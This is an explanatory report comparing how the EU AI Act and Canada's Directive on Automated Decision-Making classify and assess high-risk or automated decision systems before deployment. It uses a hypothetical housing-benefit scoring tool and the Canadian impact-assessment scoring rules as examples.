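# Testing and third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems before deployment: the EU AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

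## What the two sets of rules are and whom they bind

The EU AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making both require organisations to check certain computer systems before using them on people. The AI Act is a European Union law that applies to companies and public bodies. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or guides a surgical robot. The Canadian directive is an administrative rule that the federal government set for its own departments. It covers automated decision systems, meaning any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, from a simple scoring formula to a large language model.

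Both sets of rules respond to much the same worry. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. It can therefore be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or a public benefit. A mistake in a scoring model also affects more cases than one officer's mistake would, because it recurs in every similar case until somebody notices it.

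A hypothetical government agency uses a tool to process housing benefit applications. It receives 100,000 applications a year, 60,000 from eligible people and 40,000 from ineligible people. The tool scores each application. Applications with high scores are approved automatically, and the rest go to an officer.

Such a tool would come under the AI Act if a European agency ran it, and under the directive if a Canadian federal department did. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the assessment of benefit applications as a typical case, along with any system that generates a score about a client. The directive also covers partial automation, so it would apply even though an officer takes part in the process.

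### Four kinds of check

*Testing* measures what a system does. The housing agency could run its tool on old applications whose correct outcomes it already knows and count how many ineligible people the tool would have approved. That count alone is not enough to decide whether the tool is fit for use.

*Impact assessment* is a judgment about what the system may do to people. In the example, an eligible family with a low score waits for an officer rather than being refused. Whether the family is merely inconvenienced or loses its home depends on the length of the queue and how close applicants tend to be to eviction, and no accuracy test of the model measures either. Canadian departments make this judgment with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment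 tool*. The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public authorities that use high-risk systems, and from organisations that use them to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, as Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

The AI Act defines *conformity assessment* as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements (*Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Test results are only part of the proof, so a very accurate system can still fail because its provider wrote no proper documentation or gave officers no way to override it. The Canadian directive has no procedure with the same legal effect.

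An *audit* here means a check by someone other than the organisation that built or runs the system. The auditor may repeat the tests or only read the file. A conformity assessment is an audit if a notified body, which is an independent organisation, carries it out, but not if the provider assesses its own system under internal control. Canada's nearest equivalent is peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* accepts university staff, researchers from civil society organisations, outside vendors and experts from federal institutions as reviewers. A reviewer can therefore come from another part of the same government, and is then less independent than one from outside it.

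### The AI Act as product-safety law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though its parts apply from different dates. It sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and requires disclosure for some other systems, such as chatbots. Most AI carries no special duties. The testing and assessment requirements apply to high-risk systems.

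A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Its use may be on the Annex III list, which includes exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring. Or the system may be a product that EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product.

The second route reflects the Act's origins in EU product regulation. The Act's legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the single market, and Article 1, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists improving how that market functions as a purpose alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act follows the method the EU has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators write general requirements, and the manufacturer shows that the product meets them and puts a mark on it. The product can then be sold in every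 member state, and authorities police the market afterwards. For most products, no public authority approves the individual item before it is sold.

The AI Act gives the manufacturer's role to the *provider*, which develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If the housing agency buys its tool from a software company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer, but an agency that builds its own tool is both. Under Article 25 (reproduced from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*), a deployer, importer or distributor that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. An agency that rebrands a purchased tool could therefore become responsible for the whole conformity assessment.

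The requirements stand in Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 is the general duty to comply, and the others each cover one subject:

- risk management over the system's whole life (Article 9)
- the quality and governance of data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- automatic logs of the system's operation (Article 12)
- instructions that let deployers understand and use the system properly (Article 13)
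- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The AI Act's requirements are broadly worded. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to use these standards, but a system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, unless the authorities show otherwise. Without a standard, the provider of a housing-benefit tool, for example, has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and justify that decision if challenged.

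Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The provider may then sell the system or put it into use. The marking is the provider's own statement that the system complies, and does not by itself show that an outsider has examined anything.

After that, the market surveillance authorities take over. A provider must be able to demonstrate conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request, and authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled. National authorities do most of this work, but the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose AI model (one usable for many different tasks, such as a large language model) when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system.

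### The postponement of July 2026

The high-risk duties were to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates. It is dated 8 July and took effect six days before the first duties were due to apply.

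| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative bodies, explained in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, why they postponed the original date of August 2026. The harmonised standards were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that might have been used instead. Member states were also late in setting up the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date under those conditions would have raised compliance costs beyond what that date could justify.

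The argument about standards is persuasive because Articles 8 to 15 set few numerical requirements. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines. The legislators also said that the amendments preserve the level of protection intended by the Act. That is harder to accept for anyone who applies for a benefit before December 2027, because the agency's tool needs no conformity assessment under the Act for sixteen months longer than planned. Systems already in use are also partly exempt, so the new dates will not bring every system under the rules at once.

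Other parts of the Act already apply, including the first prohibitions, since February 2025, and the rules on notified bodies, since August 2025. But as of December 2026, no provider has been legally required to take a high-risk system through the full procedure, so experience with the Act's checks is limited to preparing for them. Canadian departments have worked under the Directive since 2020.

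### The Canadian directive

The directive is an internal government policy issued by the Treasury Board, the committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the federal government is run. Parliament did not vote on it. Officials began drafting in October 2017, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and launched the directive on 4 March 2019. New systems have had to comply since 1 April 2020.

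The Canadian directive's stated aim is to reduce risks to clients, federal institutions and Canadian society, and to make decisions more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment places each system at one of four impact levels, and the duties increase with the level, whereas the AI Act separates high-risk systems from all others.

The government can amend the directive without legislation and has done so several times. It made a minor update in 2021 and substantial changes on 25 April 2023. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a letter from the government's chief information officer to heads of department, lists the 2023 changes. They extended the directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and security screening. They also required departments to publish the impact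 assessment and the findings of the peer review before launch, and strengthened the rules on testing for bias. The amendments of 24 June 2025 tightened the rules on testing and monitoring again, gave senior officials more responsibility and added more detailed questions to the assessment.

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. According to the Government of Canada guide, the directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays benefits as well as collecting taxes, because of the statute that created the agency. It also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, although it covers the Department of National Defence. Provinces and cities have their own rules or none. The directive would therefore not apply to a housing benefit run by the revenue agency or a province, even if the benefit used a tool much like the one in the example.

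The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* does not bind companies, though it has some effect on those that sell to the government. Under the 2023 text, a department that licenses proprietary software must make sure that the government keeps the right to access and test it, and to let outside parties audit it. These requirements apply to the vendor through its contract. The department remains responsible for compliance, normally through the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, whether it built the system or bought it.

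Enforcement of Canada's Directive is also internal, with no outside regulator and no scale of fines. The Treasury Board responds to non-compliance with whatever measures it considers appropriate within its powers under the Financial Administration Act.

### Canadian rules for companies

The federal government also tried to legislate for the private sector. In June 2022 it tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with most of the detail left to later regulations. It never came to a final vote. Attard-Frost's *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2025) recounts how it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which ended every bill still before the House of Commons. AIDA had already met opposition. Mondaq's *The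 Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* notes that many people objected to the lack of significant consultation with industry or civil society before the government introduced it.

No direct successor has appeared. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) reports that a national AI strategy published in 2026 pointed towards targeted legislation on AI risks. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, is mainly a new privacy law for the private sector, and the law firm Gowling WLG notes that it contains no standalone AI statute.

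Bill C-36 covers automated decisions and defines an automated decision system in almost the same words as the directive. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* describes two duties for companies whose systems make predictions, recommendations or decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people. They would have to publish a general account of how they use the system, and explain a particular result to an affected person who asks. Both duties concern disclosure, so a company could meet them without testing the system before launch.

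Under the bill, a new regulator could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill had still not become law in mid-September 2026, when the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised a conference in Montréal "a regulator with teeth" (McLauchlan, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026). Another federal bill from June deals with harmful content from chatbots and how they should respond to users in crisis (Global News, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

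## Deciding whether a system must be assessed

Under the AI Act, the provider must decide whether its system is high-risk before selling it or putting it into service. Under the Canadian directive, the department decides whether its tool is an automated decision system. Neither needs an authority to confirm its decision first. A mistake at this stage can be more serious than most later ones, because a system wrongly left out skips the tests and reviews entirely.

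The AI Act applies only to AI systems. Under Article 3, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A tool that only adds up points under a formula written by officials may therefore fall outside the Act, even if important decisions depend on the total.

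The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May and was open for public comment until 23 July. In September the Commission's help page still listed the guidelines as a draft. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But they contain far more worked examples than the Act, and Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them.

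### The product route

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

The July 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The old definition did not explain what a safety function was, and the European Parliament and Council feared it would make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. They therefore excluded systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

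In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component. Software that decides where the empty car should wait is there for efficiency, and is not a safety component unless a fault in it could hurt somebody. To rely on this exclusion, the manufacturer still has to work out what happens when the software fails.

The amendments also removed some products from this route. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as certain kinds of radio interference. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

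### The eight areas of Annex III

Most high-risk systems that make or support decisions about people qualify under Annex III, which lists particular uses in each of eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas and electricity supply |
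| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruiting staff, managing workers |
| Essential services and benefits | Judging eligibility for benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
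| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

The list is exhaustive, so a system can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of software that allocates office desks, which operates in the workplace but does not evaluate workers or affect their employment rights. Annex III exempts fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring, but not from the entry on benefits. The Commission considers a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims high-risk, because a flagged claim may be delayed, suspended or refused.

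Classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This test is hard to apply to general-purpose systems. The European Commission would treat such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales brochure showed the system screening job applicants. An agency that buys an ordinary chatbot and adapts it to judge benefit claims changes its intended purpose and, as with rebranding, takes on the provider's obligations.

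A system stays on the list even when a person makes the decision. The Commission reasons that the person's involvement does not change what the system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system performs one of the limited tasks that Article 6(3) exempts.

### The exemptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption is available if the system is intended for at least one of four kinds of task:

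- A narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned pages into text or finding duplicate files.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already finished. An example is a program that tidies the language of a manager's completed promotion report without changing the rating.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The system may point out that a finished decision looks unusual, but a person must properly review the case before anything changes.
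- Preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an officer may need.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A program that files documents in fixed folders may qualify, but one that marks them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because that involves evaluating the evidence. Giving an officer general information can count as preparatory work, but recommending what to do with a particular case does not. However, a provider that meets one of the conditions does not have to show separately that its system is harmless, and the Commission accepts that an exempt system may still carry certain risks.

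None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but using those details to predict something about them normally is. Most systems that score individuals therefore cannot be exempted.

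It also protects people the provider may not have considered. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment tool that detects departures from a company's past hiring decisions. The tool remains high-risk even if it seems to fit the third exemption and never profiles an applicant, because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

### What a provider must record

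A provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment before the system is sold or used, and give the document to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in the EU's public database. The European Commission expects the provider to describe the system's intended purpose in the assessment and explain why the system falls under Annex III. The provider should then state which exemption it relies on and why, and explain why the system does not profile people.

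The 2026 amendment reduced the information required in the register and kept the duties to register and to document the assessment. The European Parliament and Council described registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but considered the original entry too burdensome for systems that pose no significant risk.

A market surveillance authority can re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements, and the provider faces penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid them. The authority can use the register to find systems to check. However, a provider that thinks its system falls outside Annex III altogether is not claiming an exemption under Article 6(3), so this rule does not require it to document or register anything. Mistakes by these providers are therefore the hardest to detect.

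### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the cut-off date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council refer to systems marketed before the relevant provisions apply, which suggests that the cut-off has moved to the postponed dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

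The grace period covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its credit-scoring software before the cut-off, it can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. This avoids treating identical copies differently. It also rewards a company for launching early and leaving the design alone, even where a redesign would make the system more accurate.

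The Act does not precisely define a significant change. Recital 177 equates the term with "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system never had an initial conformity assessment, so its provider has no agreed baseline for measuring the change.

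Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A European housing agency that started using its tool in 2026 could therefore run it until then without meeting the high-risk requirements. A private bank's unchanged credit-scoring system has no equivalent deadline.

### The Canadian test

Under the Canadian directive, whether a system must be assessed depends on whether it makes or supports an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Clients include businesses as well as individuals, so the directive can cover a decision about a company's permit. The EU's entry on public benefits, by contrast, covers only decisions about natural persons.

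The type of technology matters much less under Canada's directive than under the EU AI Act, since even a simple scoring formula can be covered. But according to the Government of Canada, the directive doesn't cover a system that only performs calculations or applies clear criteria set by law, such as a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation requires it. A program that weighs several signs of hardship using rules drafted by experienced officers would be covered, even without machine learning.

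The system must also be in production, meaning that it affects real clients. Laboratory experiments are exempt, but a small pilot is covered if its results contribute to actual decisions. National security systems are also exempt, although the government advises departments to follow as many of the directive's requirements as they safely can. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception.

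Some organisations are excluded whatever their systems do. Besides the revenue agency and the armed forces, the guide names Invest in Canada Hub, whose founding statute takes it outside the directive. The position of Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, is less clear. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed bringing them under the directive. The June 2025 guide does not mention them, but it gives only examples of excluded institutions.

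Systems developed or bought before April 2020 come under the directive only if a department has significantly modified them. Under the Government of Canada's guide, significant modifications include improving a system's analytical capabilities, extending it to a new group of clients or using it for another service. Security patches and routine maintenance don't count, nor does retraining a model if its functioning stays much the same. The guide gives no date by which unmodified older systems must comply. An unmodified Canadian tool from 2018 could therefore stay outside the directive indefinitely, while an equivalent tool at a European public authority would have to comply with the AI Act by August 2030.

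### The housing-benefit tool under both tests

The housing agency's tool is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets the definition of an AI system. The European Commission lists housing benefits among the essential benefits, and the tool both evaluates eligibility and grants the benefit to high scorers. It would be high-risk even if an officer made every decision. None of the exemptions applies, because scoring an application is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and a score that predicts an applicant's eligibility from personal data is very likely to be profiling.

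In Canada, the directive would cover the same tool unless it only applied clear legal criteria, such as a fixed income limit, and did not replace anyone's judgment.

Suppose the agency instead buys a tool that sorts attachments into folders for leases, payslips and identity documents, and marks exact duplicates. An officer reads every file and decides every case. The European Commission concludes that a very similar tool for visa applications could be exempt if it doesn't rank or hide documents or suggest what to do next. The provider would still have to document and register it. In Canada the sorter would probably be outside the directive, because the Government of Canada excludes repetitive clerical tasks such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field.

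The two tests give different results if the tool also summarises each file for the officer. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, treats summaries of medical reports as exempt if the officer must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Under the Canadian guide, summaries for officers who determine eligibility are within scope. Canada's rule is more cautious here, with good reason, because a summary can influence a decision by leaving out the payslip that proves the applicant's case.

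The EU and Canada also differ on systems that route applications. In the EU, a system that only identifies the office or officer responsible for an application falls outside the entry on benefits. The Commission would regard the system as high-risk if it also decided whose application came first, because priority affects when people receive their benefits. Canada's directive covers a system that sorts applications by complexity using criteria that the machine has defined.

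### How classification goes wrong

Small changes in how a system is used can change whether it counts as high-risk. The European Commission treats a chatbot as exempt if it tells an officer an applicant's age, but as high-risk if it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, even though the officer remains responsible for the decision. An agency could buy the same software for either purpose. If its officers start with factual questions and gradually move to asking whether applicants qualify, the original classification no longer fits the system's use.

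Dividing a system into parts can also hide its purpose. A provider might describe the document sorter, the summary generator and the scoring model as three separate products. The European Commission would assess them together if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. The sorter would then lose its exemption, unless it was genuinely separate and did not feed material into that decision. The Commission applies the same approach to AI agents that carry out linked tasks.

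Even a careful company may not be able to tell whether its system is high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft Act. It rated 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Legislators have since added the four exemptions and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which may have settled some of those cases. But the exemptions also created new uncertainty, such as over when an influence on a decision becomes "material".

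### The dispute over Chinook

Canada's best-known dispute of this kind concerns Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that the federal immigration department introduced in 2018. It displays information from the department's main case system in a spreadsheet, so that officers can work through visa applications more quickly, and it helps them write their notes. Immigration lawyers worried that the tool encouraged hurried refusals with standardised reasons. The department replied that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and that officers make every decision.

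Neither answer is enough to exclude a tool from the directive, which also covers ordinary software and systems that only assist an officer. The Government of Canada's guide lists presenting information from multiple sources to an officer as an activity within scope. The department's better argument is that Chinook predates April 2020, so the directive would apply only if the department had significantly modified it since. An applicant who has been refused a visa is unlikely to know much about the tool's history of changes.

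The Federal Court considered Chinook in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), in which an applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit. Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, which conflicts with the department's description of the tool, but he found that a visa officer had made the decision. In his view, the use of artificial intelligence did not change the court's task, which was to determine whether the process had been fair and the decision reasonable. He upheld the refusal. He did not decide whether Chinook should have undergone an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and his reasoning suggests that applicants will struggle to get an answer by challenging individual refusals.

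## Completing the impact assessment

Once a Canadian department knows that the directive covers its tool, it completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The AIA score determines how much the department must do before launch. A European housing agency would instead write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which has no score.

### How the Canadian form works

A department completes the AIA twice, first at the start of the design phase to learn which requirements it has to plan for, and again before launch to check that the answers still describe the system it has built. The Government of Canada recommends doing this with a team that knows the service, the data and the software. The department must also consult its lawyers, and it should involve its privacy office and specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for working out how a programme affects different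 groups of people.

The 65 risk questions fall into six areas, which carry up to 169 points between them.

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, groups served, risk of fraud | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
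| Decision | Type of service | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; whether they can be reversed | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, bias | 16 | 55 |

The total is the *raw impact score*. The other 41 questions concern mitigation and are worth up to 77 points: 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as data quality checks, audit trails, an appeal process and privacy safeguards.

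A mitigation score of at least 80% of the maximum reduces the raw score by 15%. The cut-off is 61.6 points, so a department with 61 points gets no reduction, while one with 62 gets the same reduction as one with the maximum.

The *current score* is what remains after any deduction. The impact level depends on this score as a percentage of 169: Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more. The published bands leave small gaps between whole percentages, so a score of 85 points (50.3%) falls between Levels II and III.

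### What each level requires

The table gives the requirements from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposal that preceded the amendments of June 2025. The amended directive numbers some provisions differently, so its wording may also differ in places. The table omits peer review, which starts at Level II.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
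|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Notice must also point to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation published online | Also an individual explanation with each refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
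| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Training | General training for each role | As Level I | Also covers technical aspects, and must recur | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The individual explanation must give the main factors behind the decision, such as the weights in a score, and describe how officers used the system's output. A refused housing applicant would therefore learn the main reasons for the refusal, not just that an automated system was used.

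At every impact level, departments must test their systems, monitor the outcomes and tell clients how they can challenge a decision.

The proposal mostly added duties at the lower levels. Under the 2023 text, a Level I system needed no notice, and no particular official had to approve a system at Level I or II. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted clients to know about every automated decision system and a senior official to be accountable for each one.

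For a benefits agency, the division between Levels II and III matters most, because at Level III the system can no longer make the final decision. Departments do let systems make final decisions at the lower levels. For a project to reduce the backlog in employment insurance, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list requirements that match Level II in an older version of the directive and allow decisions "without direct human involvement".

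### Scoring the housing-benefit tool

Some answers for the housing tool are straightforward. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the questions and names housing benefits under social assistance. The housing tool uses personal information and scores every applicant.

Other answers depend on judgment. The department has to choose between full automation, in which the system makes the decision, and partial automation, in which it supports an officer. The housing tool does both, depending on the applicant's score. The department must also grade the effects of the decision on a four-level scale from "reversible" to "irreversible". The agency can usually correct a wrongful approval by stopping payment, though a family that has spent the money may struggle to repay it. An eligible family that waits too long for an officer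 may be evicted, and a later payment wouldn't reverse the eviction.

In its latest review, the Secretariat added a question about the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. It covers ineligible applicants the tool approves and, on a natural reading, eligible applicants it sends to the queue. The two groups suffer very different harms, but the department gives a single grade for both.

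Suppose that the department's answers earn 12 points for the project, 7 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 35 for impact and 26 for data. The raw score is then 93, which is 55% of the maximum of 169 and corresponds to Level III before mitigation. If the mitigation score is at least 62, the deduction lowers the score to about 79, or 47%, which corresponds to Level II.

The deduction therefore determines whether the agency may approve applications automatically. At Level III, the tool could only advise, and an officer would have to make the final decision on all 100,000 applications a year. At Level II, the tool can approve the high scorers by itself. Level II also allows the assistant deputy minister to authorise the launch without approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, and removes the requirement for recurring technical training for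 staff.

The same thing happens to any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58%. A system with a raw score between 76% and about 88% falls from Level IV to Level III, so the department no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

There is a case for the deduction, since good safeguards reduce risk and departments might put less effort into them if they didn't affect the score. But the deduction is the same 15% whichever measures earn the points. The housing agency could collect its 62 points for audit trails, privacy controls and data checks without hiring more officers to shorten the queue. It could even qualify without consulting anyone, since the other measures are worth 67 points, or 87% of the maximum. The agency can avoid human review of each decision, which is itself a safeguard, by scoring well on measures that don't replace it.

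### A hiring tool that dropped a level

The margin can be narrow, as it was in a real assessment of a pilot project that used AI to score job candidates. The Government of Canada reports a raw score of 33, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 28, which placed the tool at Level I.

These figures fit the previous version of the form, in which the Government of Canada set maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. On that scale the raw score was 26%, just inside Level II, and the deduction lowered it to 22%, which is in Level I. The deduction required a mitigation score of at least 36.8, and the pilot scored 37. With one mitigation point fewer, it would have stayed at Level II. The directive required peer review, a Gender-based Analysis Plus and a notice to candidates at Level II, but none of these at Level I.

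This doesn't show that anybody adjusted an answer to reach 37. But when a department scores its own form and the form has a sharp cut-off, a reader who sees only the result can't tell whether the team answered every question honestly or adjusted its answers to get a convenient score.

The form also makes low scores easy to reach because the Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This lowers the impact level early in a project, when the team knows least. The second assessment, before launch, should correct this if the team has found the answers by then. Under the 2025 wording, departments can answer "unsure" to a few questions, such as whether the training data represents the clients, but they must explain why.

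Because the points are added together, low scores in one area can also offset high scores for severe harm in another. A system that scored the maximum for project, decision and impact but zero in the other three areas would have 82 points, or 49%, which is Level II even before any deduction. Every benefits tool would score some points on data because it uses personal information, but a simple tool with tidy records can still end up at a lower level than its effects on people would suggest. The Secretariat's proposal describes Level IV decisions as likely to have "irreversible and perpetual impacts", but under the scoring, irreversible effects alone do not place a system at Level IV.

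If the level of human involvement depended only on the answers about impact, this problem and the effect of the deduction would disappear, but departments would still be scoring their own impacts.

### Publishing and updating the AIA

After privacy officials review the assessment, the department must publish the final results online before launch, in English and French and in an accessible format. The results appear on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, whose entries include disability benefits for veterans, work permits for foreign graduates and passport services. The portal shows the department's written answers as well as its score, so readers can compare the grade for economic harm, for example, with the reason given for it.

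After launch, the department has to review and update the AIA on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive does not set the interval between scheduled reviews. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle large volumes, affect many clients, operate in fast-changing conditions or are rated Level III or IV. The housing tool's volume would be enough to call for more frequent reviews.

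Safeguards that the department adds after the assessment don't change the impact level unless it completes a new AIA. A department with a Level III system that has since improved its mitigation score could therefore complete the form again and drop to Level II without changing anything about the system's decisions.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the EU assessment, because the harm depends partly on how an organisation uses a system. A software company that sells the same scoring tool to twenty agencies doesn't know how long applicants wait at each one.

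Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must complete the assessment when they use a high-risk system from the Annex III list. A company that runs a housing scheme for a city would normally count. Banks that score credit and insurers that price life or health cover must also complete it, whether or not they provide a public service. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Ordinary private employers that screen job applicants with a high-risk tool are also exempt, although an unjustified rejection can harm a person as much as a refused loan.

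The deployer completes the assessment before it first uses the system. It has to cover six points:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

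The housing agency would explain that the tool scores each application throughout the year and approves those with high scores. The people affected might include applicants with irregular earnings, whose payslips fit the model badly, and children who live with an applicant but are not clients themselves. The specific risks would include eviction during a long wait and a demand for repayment after a wrongful approval. For the last point in the assessment, the agency could commit to a maximum waiting time and to suspending automatic approval if the wait exceeds it.

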